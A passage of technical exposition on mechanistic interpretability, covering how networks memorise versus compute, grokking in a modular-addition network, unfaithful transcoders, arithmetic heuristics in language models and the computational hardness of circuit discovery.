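Experiments give the pessimistic view better support. Researchers trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers and found them no easier to interpret. This suggests that training does not organise memory in a way people readily recognise, although failing to find any organisation does not prove there is none.

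Recalling athletes' sports is not pure memorisation either, since a probe given only the last part of a name does better than guessing. The team calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". Another example is forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. A good explanation here would be a rule plus a list of exceptions, which is also how a two-part code would describe the answers.

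Later research has found more structure in recall. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports that language models complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding up contributions from several different, independent mechanisms. One might favour anything connected with the Colosseum and another might favour countries, so that Italy gets the highest total.

Another possibility is that networks store facts in associative memories. To store the fact that a vector u₁ (a name) goes with a vector v₁ (a sport), we add the product v₁u₁ᵀ to a grid of weights W, and do the same for every other fact. To retrieve a fact, we multiply W by the name's vector:

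W uⱼ = Σ vᵢ (uᵢ · uⱼ)

If the name vectors have length 1 and are almost at right angles, every term except vⱼ nearly vanishes. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that the number of facts such a memory can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, and that a small transformer can use these memories to answer an artificial recall task perfectly. The proof shows that it is possible to explain briefly and exactly how a transformer retrieves facts even when the facts follow no rule, but it does not establish that Pythia works this way.

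### A network that replaces its table with a rule

The modulo-113 network first memorised answers and later learned to compute them. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right while doing badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

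The finished network adds by rotation, using five frequencies. Part of the evidence is in its middle layer, where 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

A memorised table would be spread over all the frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues could use these five to distinguish memorisation from the rule. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, and it falls as the rule develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five are removed. It rises as the network comes to use the rule for answers it had memorised.

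| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

For 8,000 epochs, the network's accuracy barely changed while the rule formed inside it. It still answered the training pairs correctly and failed on the others. Its accuracy improved suddenly only later, when training removed what was left of the lookup table. During the middle phase, the output combined lookup and rotation, so neither was a correct explanation on its own.

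Training favours the rule because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never grokked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes Varma and colleagues' theory that grokking is a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while the generalising circuit, which applies the rule, needs the same weight for any number of examples. The theory predicted that a network could go back to memorising if researchers trained it further on too few examples, and that with an intermediate number it might learn the rule only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

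Researchers can calculate the two measures only after they have found the five frequencies in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could therefore reconstruct the change but had no general way to predict when it would happen.

### Tables that the network does not contain

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and describe a network as a lookup table when it actually computes its outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, shows how this can happen with a transcoder, which imitates a layer using sparse features.

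The layer to be imitated takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each input number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such lists found the right features, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each number. Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognises p and outputs p:

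p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the input p gives p·p = 3, and the feature outputs exactly p. The usual features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p. In effect, the transcoder had stored p and its output as a row in a lookup table, whereas the original layer treats p like any other list.

The sparsity penalty encourages memorisation because computing the absolute values of p takes three active features, while looking them up takes one. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the strength of the penalty multiplied by how often p was repeated.

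The stored answer for p is correct, so comparing outputs on p cannot reveal the problem, but changing the input slightly can. If we reduce the first number from 1 to 0.9, the real layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …). The stored feature, with the values of λ and b above, outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …), because it changes all three numbers together.

Olah's proposed remedy is based on this difference. A layer's Jacobian is the grid of numbers that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. During training, Olah penalised the squared difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. Calculating the whole grid would be very expensive, so he compared the effects of small changes in random directions v:

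E‖J_layer v − J_transcoder v‖²

In the toy model, matching the Jacobian removed the memorised feature and left the others slightly distorted. It may work less well elsewhere, because a transcoder can learn to produce the right Jacobian with features that are barely active. In a model with superposition, an exact match would also be undesirable, since part of the Jacobian is only a side effect of features sharing neurons. Olah describes the results as very preliminary. A memorised feature is also not always a mistake, because a faithful transcoder ought to contain one for p if the original model had memorised p.

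A cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent how a model works more easily than an ordinary transcoder can, because its features can contribute to several later layers at once, while an ordinary transcoder has to match the model after every layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a handmade two-layer network. The network's first layer compares a with b and c with d, and its second layer checks whether both pairs differ. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but used no features in the second layer. Four of its features recognised the four inputs for which the answer is "true". Cutting the connection between the network's two layers breaks the network, but the transcoder's one-step account doesn't predict this. The evidence that this also happens in language models is indirect, since nobody knows their true circuits.

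### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models appear to do arithmetic with neither a table of answers nor a general method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =" with numbers up to 1,000. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the text, and neurons in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers kept only this circuit and fixed everything else at its average activation, they preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance by their measure. In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for a given operator.

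Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. No single rule identifies the answer, but several together can. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those that end in 8. Then 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, is the only number whose score all three raise.

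Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by removing all the neurons that follow a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which the rule applies, and by less on other problems. It fell much further when they removed neurons from several of the rules that apply to a problem. These results are good evidence that the rules contribute to the answers. The finding that 91 per cent of the important neurons follow a recognisable rule is weaker, because the researchers chose the types of rule themselves and counted a neuron as following a rule if a little over 60 per cent of the relevant problems matched.

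The collection of rules is much shorter than a table. A table of answers to the 501,501 additions of two whole numbers with a sum of at most 1,000 would take about five million bits, at about 10 bits per answer. Describing 3,200 neurons at, say, 50 bits each would take 160,000 bits. But a list of the neurons' rules would not predict the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, although they had expected it to fail on problems that too few rules covered. A slightly weaker total push towards the right answer distinguished the problems it got wrong. To explain the errors, we would also have to record how strongly each neuron responds to each problem, which would make the description much longer and more like a table.

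Unlike the modulo-113 network, the language models showed no sign of replacing one method with another. In Pythia-6.9B, the narrow rules accumulated gradually and already accounted for most of the arithmetic at the earliest stage the researchers examined, after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps. They could therefore have missed an earlier phase of memorisation. Models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently, since the written methods people learn at school depend on separate digits.

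### Whether large networks have short descriptions

Arithmetic has a short general rule, whether or not a language model uses it, but much of what a capable network learns has no such rule. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of this follows from a principle, so a system with the same knowledge has to store it. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same to be true of thousands of other categories.

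They make a similar point about the board game Go, which has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games. A rule that eliminates half of them is almost useless. Players have long tried, without much success, to reduce good play to a book of instructions. Unlike in tic-tac-toe, any small set of rules leaves out a lot about how to play better.

Lillicrap and Kording also reject a comparison with physics. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well without tracking its atoms because the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. A brain or network may not have a similar summary, since each neuron may be unique and reflect everything the system has learned.

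This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will find a short description of everything a large network does, but a weaker reason to give up on explaining particular behaviours. An explanation of how a network retrieves its facts about balloons need not contain those facts, though a description of the whole network must. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That figure reflects the methods available in 2019 and is not a lower limit. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually understand such networks, and suggest that anyone who thinks this impossible should look for a proof.

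Computer scientists have since proved that even a short explanation can be very hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed the computational complexity of circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network that produces a behaviour. They showed that many versions of the problem are intractable, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help.

Finding a network's smallest circuit is hard because a program that always found it could also solve the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a given logical formula can ever be true. Nobody knows a method that solves this problem quickly in every case. We can show the connection by building a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If no input makes the formula true, the output is always 0, and we can delete the whole network without changing its behaviour. Otherwise, we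 have to keep at least part of it. Trying every possible circuit is also impractical, because the 50,000 neurons in the athlete study have about 10¹⁵⁰⁵¹ subsets.

These results concern the worst case. Someone can design a network to hide its smallest circuit, but training may produce networks that are much easier to analyse. Researchers also rarely need the smallest circuit, and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found a useful one without proving that it was minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to discover circuits automatically with provable guarantees. The difficulty of finding a circuit is separate from the obstacle Lillicrap and Kording describe, which is the length of the explanation. A circuit full of unrelated facts may be easy to find but still need a very long explanation, and some networks may have a short explanation that no practical search would find.
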